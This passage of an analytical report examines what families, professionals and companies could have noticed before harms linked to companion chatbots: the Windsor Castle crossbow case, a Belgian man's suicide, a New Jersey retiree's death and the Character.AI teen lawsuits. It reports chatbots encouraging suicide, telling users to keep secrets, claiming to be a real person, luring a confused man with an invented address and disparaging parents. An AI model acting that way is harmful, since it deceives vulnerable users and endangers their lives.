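Hafferty reported that the family had noticed Chail's lack of energy. Chail had also lost weight, but Hafferty did not say whether they noticed. Booth reported that Chail described spending a lot of time crying in a field and shouting at his parents. His parents presumably heard the shouting but probably not the crying, and neither has a date.

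In his sentencing remarks, Hilliard said that when Chail was applying for jobs in early 2021, he was able to work, was living at home and was "not giving cause for concern" of the kind one might expect if he were becoming psychotic. That does not rule out that his family missed something in December, by which time, Hilliard found, Chail had lost touch with reality. For the later months, Hilliard found only that Chail never became incoherent or disorganised, which are the signs of psychosis that a relative with no medical training would be most likely to recognise.

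The psychiatrists disagreed about whether the evidence from people around Chail suggested a developing psychosis. Blackwood thought that nothing in the family's observations did. Hafferty found evidence of one in witness statements, which may have included the family's, as well as in Chail's messages and the assessments after his arrest. Both psychiatrists knew what Chail had gone on to do and had access to the chat log and his journal. Since they still disagreed, it would be unfair to expect his parents to have diagnosed him from low energy and bad temper.

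His mother worked in a school for children with special needs, so she was better placed than most parents to notice autism, but she suggested it only after the arrest. Guernsey Press reports that the prosecutor used this to argue that he was probably not autistic. The judge's finding suggests instead that even someone who works with such children can miss mild autism in her own son. Autism would have been a risk factor at most.

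He tried hardest to tell his twin sister about his plan. She had left for university in the autumn of 2020, around the time their grandmother died, so he had lost daily contact with someone his own age before the plan took shape.

On 23 December he told his family that he was about to begin training for the Royal Marines. He had applied to the Marines that February but later withdrew. If his parents knew about the application but not the withdrawal, the story would have been believable, although two days before Christmas is an odd time to start. He had also shaved his head as one of the last steps in becoming a Sith. If he did so before leaving home, it would have looked like preparation for the Marines.

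The best evidence of what the family understood comes from the days after the arrest, before a court case could shape anyone's memory. "Something's gone horribly wrong with our son," his father told *The Times*, in an interview quoted by Eastern Eye, adding that they were trying to figure out what. Relatives who had suspected an attack are unlikely to have said this, though he may have kept some earlier worries from a reporter.

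### Recruiters, the seller and the workplace

The recruiters met Chail while he was forming the plan, but nothing in the judge's account suggests that they saw danger. The Ministry of Defence Police turned him down in April 2021. The judge says Chail withdrew his applications to the Navy, the Marines and the Army, though the psychiatrists also say the Army rejected him after raising concerns about his liver. He wrote the incriminating line about the Grenadier Guards in his private journal.

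The Independent's *Counter terrorism chief hails brave Windsor Castle officers* reports that Dominic Murphy, a counter-terrorism commander in London's Metropolitan Police, later said vetting had worked because it kept Chail out. That was fortunate if Chail wanted to get near the royal family, but a liver problem and a few withdrawn applications do not show that vetting identified his motive. Chail speculated to Brown that he would not have committed the offence if the Ministry of Defence Police had hired him. That may be wishful thinking, but the prosecution also saw the failed applications as the point where he moved to a second stage of the plan.

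The crossbow seller had little reason to question Chail. Buyers did not need a licence and were not registered, and the main legal restriction was a minimum age of 18, according to the Home Office's *Controls on the use of crossbows on public safety grounds* (2024). A check on buyers might not have stopped Chail, because he had no convictions or psychiatric diagnosis, but it would have required someone to consider why he wanted the weapon.

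He had the crossbow sent to a workplace (his own, according to Lee) rather than his home or billing address, which kept the parcel away from his parents. A colleague who signed for it would have seen only a box, and people often have parcels delivered to work. The mask came from a forge, and anyone who saw it would probably have taken it for a costume.

### The email and the video

Chail twice tried to tell people what he was doing, both times on Christmas Day. At 01:52 he tried to send his sister his journal, a long draft email in which he wrote that he was going to "take out the Queen" and mentioned being in Windsor, but she did not receive it. He left his hotel just after three and had reached the edge of Windsor Great Park by six. If his sister had received the email and been awake to read it, she would have had about four hours to call the police before he reached the park. This was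 the only point at which a disclosure to a relative could plausibly have prevented the break-in.

The video arrived only minutes before Chail gave himself up, when he was already inside the private grounds. Hilliard puts its arrival at 08:06, four minutes before he surrendered. CPS's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*, a statement by the prosecuting authority, gives the gap as about ten minutes. His sister said the video reminded her of a terrorist's, and a friend said it terrified him. It was both leakage and a warning sign, but the recipients could have done little in the time available. The video was also the basis of the charge of threatening to kill, which brought Chail the longest of his three sentences.

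### The police and the missing review

A police spokesperson first said that security processes began "within moments" of Chail entering the grounds, according to The New Daily (2021), but the court later heard that he had been there for about two hours. The two accounts may refer to different boundaries, since Windsor has a large park around the private area near the royal residence. Chail told Brown that he had expected guards to shoot him once he was over the first gate, and was surprised when nothing happened.

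After the sentencing, Murphy denied that the case had exposed flaws in the castle's security but said the police would carry out a "learning exercise", The Independent reported. No findings from it appear to be public. The police had been more open about an earlier intruder, Aaron Barschak, who gatecrashed a royal party at Windsor in 2003. A published inquiry found that officers had failed to respond to alarms or act when a camera showed him climbing in, according to The Independent. Without a similar inquiry into Chail's case, outsiders cannot tell whether an alarm sounded in 2021 or who noticed it.

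Priti Patel, the Home Secretary, commissioned a review of crossbow law after the break-in, but the decision took more than four years. In *Controls on the use of crossbows on public safety grounds* (Home Office, 2026), the government announced that it would ban sales and license existing owners, although 86% of the people who answered its question on the subject wanted no further controls. By then it was citing murders in Bushey in 2024 and attacks in Headingley in 2025 as its reasons. In *Crossbows*, a minister's answer to Parliament in June, Jones (2026) said that consultation on the details was still to come. The review covered how Chail got his weapon, but not what his family, his recruiters or the company behind Replika might have noticed.

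### Which signs someone could have read

A reasonable relative could have seen that Chail was unhappy. The judge found that he had depression on the border between mild and moderate, with low mood, poor appetite and early waking. Those signs would have justified urging him to see a doctor, but they were common in 2021 and did not point to violence. Blackwood reminded the court that Chail was a 19-year-old whose social contact the pandemic had disrupted, "like many of his peers".

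A doctor might have learned more, but Chail might have hidden his plan from a doctor too. The nurse who examined him in custody on Christmas Day recommended detaining him under mental health law, and the specialists who saw him next thought he was psychotic. He spoke to them about voices and a special purpose, but they already knew that police had found him at Windsor Castle in a metal mask, and he no longer had a plan to protect. If a family doctor had asked about his low energy in November, he might have mentioned nothing else. He had already received some medical attention for an unrelated problem, because the Army was concerned about his liver.

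The story about Marines training was the easiest thing to check. Most parents would have had no reason to call the recruiting office, but one who did would have learned that the story was false and might then have started looking for him. The call would not have revealed where he had gone or why.

Different people held the other warning signs. His parents knew about his mood and his supposed departure, people at the workplace may have seen a parcel, online retailers had orders for a crossbow and a ladder, and recruiters had old applications. Each sign had an innocent explanation, and nobody was in a position to connect them. The judge counted it against Chail that he had taken care to prepare without revealing what he was "really up to", because this helped to show that he was still partly in control.

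The plan was clear only in Chail's messages to Sarai. He wrote in his journal that he had lied to almost everyone except his companion, and that he had also told a horse in a field the day before. This fits the idea that a chatbot can replace a human confidant, but he also seems to have confided in no one in the months before he had Replika. According to Blackwood, he knew that people outside the app might find out. This may be why he asked Sarai to keep the secret.

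Chail was arrested eight days after the message naming the Queen, and an employee who read the conversation in that time could have called the police. Hilliard does not mention anyone at the company doing so. Replika had not responded to the BBC's questions when the BBC published its account of the chats. In the same article, Valentina Pitardi, a University of Surrey researcher who has studied the app, said its makers should work with experts who can identify dangerous situations and "take the person out of the app". Removing Chail from the app would have ended the chatbot's encouragement, but he would still have had the crossbow and the plan unless someone also told the police.

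## Distress that relatives saw and reported: a Belgian suicide and a New Jersey death

Chail's parents apparently saw nothing that made them seek help. In two other cases, a wife was frightened enough to seek help before her husband died. One pressed her husband to see an emergency psychiatrist a year before his death. The other spent a whole day trying to keep her husband at home, until their son called the police.

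### Two years of climate anxiety

Nearly everything known about the Belgian man comes from one interview with his widow, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023). The newspaper called her Claire and him Pierre to protect their two young children. She would not say when he died, only that it was recent, so the date usually given for his death, March 2023, is the date of the interview.

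Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector. His employer encouraged him to start a doctorate, but the results of his latest publication disappointed him and he put the thesis aside, supposedly for a while. He then read everything he could find about climate change. He told Claire that he no longer saw any human solution to it and had placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He also became very religious and drew away from his family. Claire said the trouble had begun about two years before she spoke to the newspaper.

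Claire could see all of these changes, but they were hard to interpret because many people give up a doctorate, worry about the climate or find religion. Meloy and O'Toole count a growing preoccupation with a cause as a warning behaviour for violence, but Pierre threatened nobody. His employer may have noticed that the thesis had stalled, but La Libre does not report what his colleagues thought of it.

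About a year before he died, Pierre went through a bad period and Claire pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or to prescribe anything, and told him he was "an original", which in French means an eccentric. Pierre also saw another psychiatrist from time to time, but it is unclear whether he was still doing so in his last weeks.

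The emergency psychiatrist may have been right not to admit Pierre. A doctor in that position has to judge whether the patient is in immediate danger, and Pierre lived for another year. Sending him home without any follow-up is harder to defend, if that is what happened, but only Claire has described the visit. Her account is still the best evidence that she was worried at the time, since she is unlikely to have invented a trip to hospital in hindsight.

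### What Claire saw and what the logs contained

Six weeks before his death, Pierre began talking to Eliza, a character on the Chai app. He told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot made by an American start-up and told her not to worry. At first Claire paid little attention. Then he began typing more and more frantically on his phone and laptop, until he seemed to care about nothing else.

Unlike Sewell Setzer's mother, Claire therefore knew about the chatbot before the suicide. The knowledge was of little use to her because hardly anyone then had reason to think a chatbot was dangerous. Marcus (2023), in *The first known chatbot associated death*, called this the first report of a suicide in which a chatbot was arguably involved. Pierre had also already placed his hopes in artificial intelligence, so talking to a chatbot would not have seemed out of character.

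After he died, Claire and her relatives read the conversations saved on his computer and phone. The table compares what she had seen with what they found.

| Subject | What Claire saw while he was alive | What the logs showed |
|---|---|---|
| The climate | He read about it obsessively and said that people could not solve it | He raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity |
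| Religion | He became very religious | He said he had once been suicidal after a Bible verse that he took as a sign from Eliza |
| His family | He withdrew from them | Eliza told him that his wife and children were dead, and that he loved it more than Claire |
| The chatbot | He typed constantly | Eliza agreed with almost everything he said and did not try to talk him out of suicide |

What Claire saw could have passed for unhappiness or an eccentric enthusiasm, but in the chat logs Pierre offered to die. The logs also suggest an earlier crisis. If Pierre became suicidal after a sign from Eliza, that must have happened within the six weeks. In their last conversation, the chatbot also asked him about an act of self-harm, and he answered as though it had taken place. La Libre does not say whether Claire or his psychiatrist knew about either. If they didn't, the clearest warning signs in the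 case were recorded only in the chat.

Looking at his screen would have helped Claire only if she had looked late enough in the conversation, which began as a reasonable discussion of overpopulation, economic growth and technology. Mieke De Ketelaere, an artificial intelligence expert who put the family in touch with La Libre and read the exchanges, told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that the first exchanges were fairly standard. Someone who checked in the first week would probably have felt reassured.

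### Whether Eliza encouraged him

In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, Tim Verheyden (2023), a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, doubts that the published excerpt proves much and argues that, if anything, it shows that the chatbot, Eliza, did not stop Pierre. That reading seems too mild. In their last exchange, Eliza asked Pierre why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner, and then whether he still wanted to join Eliza. Marcus, a retired psychology professor, had a journalist translate the passage separately, and both questions have the same meaning in that translation. Eliza had earlier told Pierre that they would live together "as one person, in paradise". A sensible reader would take these replies as making death more attractive, which is encouragement even if the idea of sacrifice was Pierre's own.

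De Ketelaere suspected that people were writing the chatbot's replies to amuse themselves at Pierre's expense. The evidence offered was exclamation marks and human-sounding phrases such as "Oh, God no…". This evidence was weak, because a language model trained on human conversation produces such phrases on its own. Chai's founders gave a simpler explanation in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023). They had taken GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further, partly on human feedback. One of them, Thomas Rialan, said the company had done all the work to make it "more emotional, fun and engaging".

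### Chai's response

The other founder, William Beauchamp, told Vice that the company had worked around the clock from "the second we heard about this". His wording implies that the company learned of Pierre's state only after he died, and neither founder claimed that anyone had noticed the conversations earlier. The app would now show a helpful text beneath any conversation that might be unsafe. Chai had about five million users and, according to De Standaard's *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), only a handful of employees.

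De Standaard's reporters had tried the app, posing as a depressed person. Their chatbot tried to cheer them up a few times and then encouraged suicide, and no warning appeared. When they sent Rialan a screenshot, he replied that the bots were meant as friends and that the company had never intended to hurt anyone. A few days later he sent them a picture of the new warning. When Vice tested the app after the change, it still gave very harmful answers about suicide to a user who asked for them.

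Even a reliable warning would have reached only Pierre, so Claire would have known no more than before. It might still have led him to call a helpline, which would have been valuable. De Ketelaere thought the chatbot should have stopped the conversation as soon as the word "suicide" came up. That would have ended the encouragement, but it might also have abruptly cut Pierre off from the chatbot he had come to see as his confidante.

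### A single newspaper source

According to Verheyden, VRT and the magazine *Knack* had known about the case for weeks before La Libre published it, but neither could check it independently. VRT asked an expert acting for the family whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he could have been psychotic, and whether he was taking medication that affects behaviour. The expert dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, and VRT dropped out of the planned interview with Claire.

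Pierre's widow, who has two small children, has good reason to refuse such questions, but her refusal leaves the most important evidence missing. De Standaard says that Pierre had a history of psychological difficulties, without giving a source, and the emergency visit also suggests this. No diagnosis is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether his despair about the climate was a symptom of an illness that the emergency psychiatrist should have recognised, or a bleak opinion that he held while well enough to go home.

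The same gap weakens the claim in La Libre's headline. Claire is convinced that her husband would be alive without Eliza. Belga's *We will live as one in heaven* (2023) reports that his psychiatrist agrees, though neither Belga nor La Libre quotes the psychiatrist. Marcus thinks the chatbot may have contributed, but that nobody can establish the cause because Pierre was clearly already vulnerable. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. La Libre's reporters saw the logs, so there is little reason to doubt what Eliza wrote. But La Libre printed only a small part of the six weeks of conversation and did not say how long after the last message Pierre died.

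Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke with the family and called the death a serious precedent, The Brussels Times reported. He also set up a working group on the European Union's planned law on artificial intelligence.

### A day spent trying to stop a journey

More is known about the last day of Thongbue Wongbandue, whom friends called Bue. The Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) draws on interviews with his wife and daughter and on the transcript of his chats with Meta's "Big sis Billie", which his family gave to Reuters.

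Bue was a chef until he had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the concentration to work in a professional kitchen or even to cook at home. Apart from seeing his wife and children, he socialised mainly on Facebook, where he often stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and he had recently got lost while walking in his own neighbourhood in Piscataway, New Jersey. His wife Linda, a retired hospital worker and former nurse, booked him a dementia screening, but the first free appointment was three months away.

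On the morning of 25 March 2025 he began packing to visit a friend in New York. He had not lived in the city for decades, and Linda pointed out that he no longer knew anyone there. He brushed off her questions about whom he was seeing. She thought someone was luring him there to rob him.

Her explanation was not quite right, but it led her to act. She put their daughter Julie on the phone to talk him out of going. When that failed, she took him on an errand to the hardware store, then got him chatting with neighbours who were working on their house. Finally, she hid his phone. He still insisted he had to get to the station.

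Early that evening their son called the police. According to Linda, the officers said they could not make him stay at home, but they persuaded him to carry an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in his jacket. The Piscataway police did not answer Reuters' questions, so there is no official account of what the officers learned about his confusion or what powers they thought they had.

Bue left at 8:45 pm, jogging towards the station with a roller bag. The family watched the tracker move about two miles and stop near a university car park soon after 9:15. Linda was about to drive over to get him when the signal jumped to a hospital emergency department. He had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

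Linda had feared what would happen to him in New York, but he never got there. He was 76 and confused, and he died as a result of making the journey in a hurry and in the dark.

### What was on the phone

The family went through Bue's phone the next day. They checked his calls and texts first and found nothing about a friend in New York. Then they opened Facebook Messenger, where the messages from Big sis Billie were at the top. Linda asked who this was, and Julie saw at once that it was an AI.

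The whole transcript is only about a thousand words long. Bue's messages were often garbled, and he told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. He addressed it as a sister at first and suggested that it visit him. The chatbot turned the conversation romantic, and when it said its love was more than sisterly, he asked it to wait until they had met. It offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could come to it instead, and it gave him a street address, an apartment number and a door code.

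Bue had doubts and asked the chatbot several times whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL". Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home without that assurance, and his repeated questions make this plausible. The chat carried a notice that an AI had generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed beneath the character's name in small type, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic.

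Unusually, the chatbot encouraged something that is safe for most people, a train ride to New York. The trip was dangerous for Bue because of his condition, which he had described in the same chat. A sensible reader of the transcript would have seen the risk in sending him to an invented address.

Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages that Horwitz saw, placed no restriction on chatbots telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed passages that had allowed romantic talk with children. When Reuters published its investigation in August 2025, Meta had not changed the rules on romantic role-play with adults. It declined to comment on Bue's death. Four months after he died, Big sis Billie suggested to a Reuters reporter that they meet at a rooftop bar in Manhattan.

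### Where the help failed

Claire knew about the chatbot but not how dangerous the conversation had become, while Linda could see that her husband was in danger but didn't know a chatbot was involved. Reading the messages in time would probably have helped Claire more, because she could have gone back to a psychiatrist with her husband's written offer to sacrifice himself. That is much harder to dismiss as eccentricity than gloom about the climate.

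Linda had less to gain from seeing the messages. She had hidden the phone that contained them, but Horwitz doesn't say whether she could have unlocked it, and because she feared a robber, she had no particular reason to look for a chatbot. If she had found the messages, Julie could have told her father that nobody was waiting for him, and he might have believed her. But he had already doubted Billie and let it persuade him, and his family had been arguing with him since the morning. The police would still have been dealing with an adult who wanted to catch a train and had broken no law.

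The professionals in both cases seem to have made a narrow decision. The Belgian psychiatrist decided whether Pierre needed hospital admission or medication that day, and the New Jersey officers decided whether they could hold a man who wanted to leave. Both decisions may have been correct, but neither account mentions anyone arranging to see the man again or telling his wife what should prompt her to call back.

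A refusal can also discourage a family from asking again. A doctor had told Claire that her husband was merely an eccentric, and this may have made her slower to treat his typing as an emergency a year later. She has not said so, and La Libre describes no second attempt to get help during the six weeks.

An earlier dementia screening might have helped Bue more than anything his family tried on 25 March. A diagnosis could have given his family a reason, before he started packing, to arrange for someone to go out with him and perhaps to look at whom he was writing to at night. It would not necessarily have allowed the police to keep him at home.

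## Withdrawal and decline in teenagers: the Character.AI lawsuits

Parents in the Character.AI lawsuits saw their children change over weeks or months, and most responded by finding a therapist, cutting screen time or searching a phone. They rarely connected the changes to the app, because teenagers who have never used a chatbot often change in the same ways. The best documented cases are Sewell Setzer in Florida, Juliana Peralta in Colorado, and a Texas boy identified in court papers as J.F.

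One law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, represented all three families (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The families' accounts are very similar, and some of that similarity may come from the lawyers.

### Sewell Setzer at school and at home

Megan Garcia believes her son began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. In her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), she alleges that by May or June he was noticeably withdrawn and spending more and more time alone in his bedroom. He left his school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he was often tired and no longer engaged in his classes. The school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he began paying $9.99 a month for a Character.AI subscription, using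 a cash card meant mainly for snacks from the school vending machines.

The citations are the most reliable part of this account, since the school presumably recorded them before anyone suspected a chatbot. Garcia's explanation that he was losing sleep to the app is plausible, but it is a later inference. The subscription was the only one of these signs that pointed to Character.AI. Even if his parents had seen the payment, they could have thought it was for a game, since that is roughly what they believed such products were.

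Garcia later told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that she had noticed Sewell getting absorbed in his phone and asked who he was talking to. He said it was "just an AI bot", and she felt relieved, Fortune reports. His parents had warned him about bullies and predatory strangers online, so it was reassuring that he wasn't talking to a person. Garcia knew vaguely that he talked to a chatbot, but she didn't know he had fallen in love with it, and his truthful answer gave her little reason to ask what it wrote back.

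About five months after the first signs of withdrawal, Sewell's family found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, a condition marked by irritability and outbursts. According to the complaint, the therapist also talked to his parents about social media addiction and advised that he spend less time on social media. The therapist did not know about Character.AI, which suggests that Sewell never mentioned it. The diagnoses explained most of what the adults had seen, so looking for another cause may have seemed less urgent. The therapist has given no public account, and the complaint mentions no sessions after December.

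In the chats, Sewell was in a romantic and sexual relationship with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. After he mentioned suicide, the chatbot returned to the subject several times. It asked whether he had a plan, and when he expressed a doubt about his plan, it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. As quoted, that reply amounts to approval, but the app let users edit a chatbot's replies, and some messages in his account are marked as edited. Garcia's lawyers acknowledge that they can't tell what those messages originally said.

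### Sewell's last weekend

On Friday 23 February 2024, Sewell talked back to a teacher and said he wanted to get kicked out of school. His parents decided to keep his phone until the school year ended in May. He had gone into his mother's room to look for it after earlier confiscations, so she hid it somewhere else. That weekend he watched television and spent time in his room, and Garcia thought he was handling the loss appropriately.

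In his journal that Friday, he described the pain of having "Dany" constantly on his mind and his desperation to get back to her. Garcia learned only after his death that he had also tried to reach the app on her other devices. He spent Monday and Tuesday evening with his father. On Wednesday, back at his mother's house, he found the phone and told the chatbot that he was coming home. It encouraged him, and he took his life moments later.

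Garcia's complaint treats her son's hours alone in his bedroom as a sign of decline in the spring of 2023, but lists time in his room among the "normal things" he did on his last weekend. Both descriptions may be fair. After nine months, staying in his room was no longer a change, and his parents were probably watching for anger. His calm could have meant that he had accepted the ban or that he expected to find the phone.

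### J.F. and the three searches of his phone

J.F. was 15 when he started using Character.AI in about April 2023. He has autism and was homeschooled in East Texas. His mother, A.F., told the US Senate in *Testimony of A.F.* (2025) that he had been a happy, social boy who hugged her every night while she cooked dinner. Her December 2024 complaint, attached to the testimony, describes his decline in more detail.

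Within a few months, he had almost stopped talking and lost 20 pounds. He stopped bathing and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. When his parents limited his screen time, he screamed that they were destroying his life and threatened to report them for child abuse. He tried to run away a few times. A psychologist and other therapists could not tell the family what was wrong.

His parents knew this was an emergency, not ordinary adolescence, but they could not find the cause. A.F. was sometimes afraid to be alone with him and began researching residential facilities. When he asked to return to public school that autumn, his parents thought it would be unsafe for the other students and the staff. A.F. thought she might find the cause on his phone, so she took it three times.

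| Date (2023) | What A.F. did | How J.F. reacted | What she found |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Took the phone and read his texts, emails and notes | Became upset and pushed her | No answers |
| Late October | Took the phone again, feeling that she had missed something | Punched and kicked her and bit her hand | She reports no finding |
| About 4 November | Took the phone while he slept and read his texts again | Was asleep | A message about Character.AI to a younger sibling |

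J.F. had been trying to persuade the sibling to download the app, and his message included a screenshot of a chatbot's reply. A.F. doesn't remember the exact words, only that they were negative about her and her husband. She immediately opened Character.AI and found the conversations.

A.F.'s September search missed the chats because she looked where people write to each other or keep notes, and the chats were in an app she had no reason to open. By November, J.F. had copied part of one into a text message, where a parent would look. The complaint doesn't date the message, so he may have sent it after the search. As far as the complaint shows, the sibling had not told their parents. A.F. therefore found the chats partly because she kept looking and partly because J.F. happened to recommend the app to someone in the family.

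According to the complaint, a chatbot character had introduced J.F. to self-harm. He later wrote that he planned to show his parents his injuries so they could help him. The chatbot replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care", and he agreed. The reply may have stopped him from asking his parents directly for help. They did have some evidence of self-harm. A.F. told the Senate that he once hurt himself in front of her and his siblings, though she gave no date.

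Another chatbot suggested that killing parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The teenager's own limits allowed him two hours of free time a day. But some characters discouraged harm, including one that asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and told him to call a hotline.

A.F. believes she found the chats in time, because her son is alive. Nobody can know what he would have done otherwise, but he had already been violent towards himself and his family, so her fear for his life was reasonable. His parents replaced his phone with one that had no apps and locked away his tablet, but he said he would go back to Character.AI at the first chance. By September 2025 he had been in psychiatric hospitals and was living in a residential treatment centre, where he needed constant monitoring.

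### Juliana Peralta: praise at school, silence at dinner

Juliana Peralta was 13 when she downloaded Character.AI in August 2023, and she died by suicide less than three months later. According to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025), her parents' complaint alleges that her schoolwork suffered and that she withdrew from family meals until "silence and distance were the norm". IBTimes UK's *'You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want'* reports that her parents also allege the chatbots disturbed her sleep by messaging her when she stopped replying.

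Juliana also seemed to be doing well at school. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) reports that she was on the honour roll and that her mother, Cynthia Montoya, was used to teachers phoning to praise her daughter. One called when Juliana was in eighth grade to say she had helped a substitute teacher in distress. Juliana died in the autumn of that school year, so the call probably came while she was using the app. It does not disprove the alleged decline, but it would have reassured a parent.

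Montoya noticed that Juliana was quieter, moodier and often on her phone. "I just chalked it up to growing up," she said in CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*. She assumed Juliana was texting friends more than usual, because typing to a chatbot looks like texting. Both parents said in CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* that Juliana had mild anxiety but had been doing well.

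Montoya took the change more seriously than her remark about growing up suggests. She recognised that her daughter Juliana was struggling and booked a therapist, but Juliana died about a week before the appointment. The booking is good evidence that Montoya was concerned at the time but saw no need for emergency care.

Juliana was much more open with Hero, a chatbot based on a video game character. CBS News reporters read more than 300 pages of their conversations and counted 55 times she told it she felt suicidal. Hero told her to stop talking that way, suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt and advised her to see the therapist, according to The Washington Post. Her parents emphasise in their complaint that it gave her no crisis resources and kept encouraging her to come back. Although Hero discouraged suicide, it may have made matters worse if its sympathy left her feeling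 less need to tell anyone else.

She did post about her mental health a handful of times outside the app, on Discord and TikTok, and one post seemed to refer to suicide. That was leakage, but Montoya found the posts only much later, and a lawyer who reviewed them thought they did not stand out.

Officers who came to the house after Juliana's death found Character.AI open on her phone and recorded it in their report. Montoya received the report six months later but did not recognise the app's name and associated it with her daughter's interest in Disney and anime characters. She learned what was in the chats only in 2025, after the lawyer noticed that Juliana and Sewell had written the same phrase, "I will shift", in their notebooks. The police report suggests that the phrase referred to moving one's consciousness into another reality.

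### Why the signs looked ordinary

A parent who sees a tired, irritable teenager with a phone could explain it in at least three ways, each of which can account for nearly everything in these cases.

| What adults saw | Growing up | Depression | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late for school, asleep in class | Stays up late | Sleeps badly | Talks to the chatbot at night |
| Leaves a team | Has new interests | Has lost interest in most things | Wants the time for the chatbot |
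| Silent at dinner | Wants privacy | Has no energy for company | Confides in the chatbot instead |
| Angry when the phone goes | Resents rules | Is irritable | Has lost contact with a companion |

The explanations can also all be true at once. A depressed boy may turn to a chatbot because it is available at two in the morning, sleep less as a result and become more depressed. Garcia alleges that Sewell went through a similar cycle, but that it began with the chatbot. The order matters a great deal for blame, but his teachers would have seen much the same behavior either way.

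Looking directly for chatbot use would not have narrowed the search much either. In surveys, about one in three American high school students reported persistent sadness or hopelessness (Michigan Public, 2024). Nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, Duffy reports. The surveys come from different years, but if sadness and daily use were unrelated, roughly one teenager in ten would have both. Very few such teenagers die by suicide or attack anyone.

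The charity Common Sense Media (2024) links overreliance on AI companions to trouble with grades, friends, sleep and stress. It is reasonable for parents to watch for these problems, but a bad break-up can cause them too.

Few parents would consider J.F.'s weight loss and violence normal. Sewell's and Juliana's signs were less serious, and were worrying only when compared with how each had been a few months earlier. Both families noticed the change and sought professional help. Their main mistake, if it was one, was to treat the problem as one that could wait for weekly appointments. More searching questions about the phone, particularly "What does it say to you?", might have shown them that it was more urgent, though a teenager could refuse to answer, as J.F. refused to unlock his tablet.

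### How parental controls missed the app

J.F.'s parents had set his Apple device to block any app with an age rating above 12+. Until July 2024, Character.AI was rated 12+ in Apple's store, so J.F. could install it without asking them. Garcia and A.F. allege that the company misrepresented its product to get the lower rating, but no court has decided whether it did.

Age ratings suit films better than companion chatbots. A reviewer can watch a whole film before rating it, but a chatbot writes new text for every user, so nobody can read all of it in advance. Screen-time limits restrict only the amount of use, so they treat two hours with a chatbot that criticises a boy's parents the same as two hours of chess.

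Stricter controls did not always help. The parents of T.S., a Colorado girl who needed a smartphone for a medical condition, blocked internet access and vetted every app she asked for, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025). In August 2025 they discovered she had been using Character.AI anyway. Juliana's parents charged devices in the hallway overnight and occasionally checked the apps on her phone, but Montoya said she didn't know she "needed to look for it".

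### When parents took the app away

The children's reactions to losing their phones may have been the most informative sign in these cases. Sewell kept looking for ways back to the app, and J.F. attacked his mother. But many parents have had a furious argument with their child over a phone, and few would conclude from one that the child was in love with a chatbot or discussing self-harm with it.

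In December 2024, the mother of a New York girl called Nina read about Sewell's death and permanently blocked Character.AI, which she had believed was for creative writing. Nina then attempted suicide and spent five days in intensive care, according to The Washington Post. Her lawyers say that she has recovered and no longer uses the app.

Nina's mother had the general warning that Garcia had lacked, and she acted on it, but she apparently did not know what Nina had written. Gold's *More families sue Character.AI developer* reports an allegation that Nina once told a character "I want to die" when a time limit was about to lock the app. A parent who had read that message would have had good reason to arrange help before blocking the app.

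These cases do not establish that confiscating the phones caused the harm. Parents usually take a phone when things are already going badly, so a crisis soon afterwards may have been coming anyway. Sewell's death five days after his phone was confiscated fits either explanation. Had he kept the phone, he would also have kept access to a chatbot that had discussed suicide with him.

### Character.AI's defence

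Character.AI expressed sympathy for the families. A spokesperson told Gold that the company invested "tremendous resources" in safety and had launched a separate version for under-18s and a Parental Insights feature. But a notice directing users to a suicide helpline appeared only around October 2024, and the company announced it the day after Garcia sued. By then Sewell and Juliana were dead, and A.F. had found her son's chats almost a year earlier.

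The app also had a disclaimer that users should treat everything a character wrote as fiction. Garcia alleges that Sewell was too young to understand that Daenerys was not real. But his answer to his mother, that it was a bot and not a person, suggests he did understand. He seems to have loved it anyway, in which case he would have learned nothing from the disclaimer.

In court, the company relied mostly on legal arguments, including that the chatbots' messages were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In May 2025, Judge Conway dismissed part of Garcia's suit but let the rest go forward. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told the Senate that the court had so far rejected the free-speech argument. The company also claimed that some of Sewell's last messages were trade secrets. His mother could not read them, though her lawyers could.

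In J.F.'s case, Character.AI pressed for private arbitration under its terms of use, which A.F. said capped the company's liability at $100. She also said the company had made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the team treating him. Google, which the families also sued, said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never designed or managed its technology.

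### The settlements and later limits on minors

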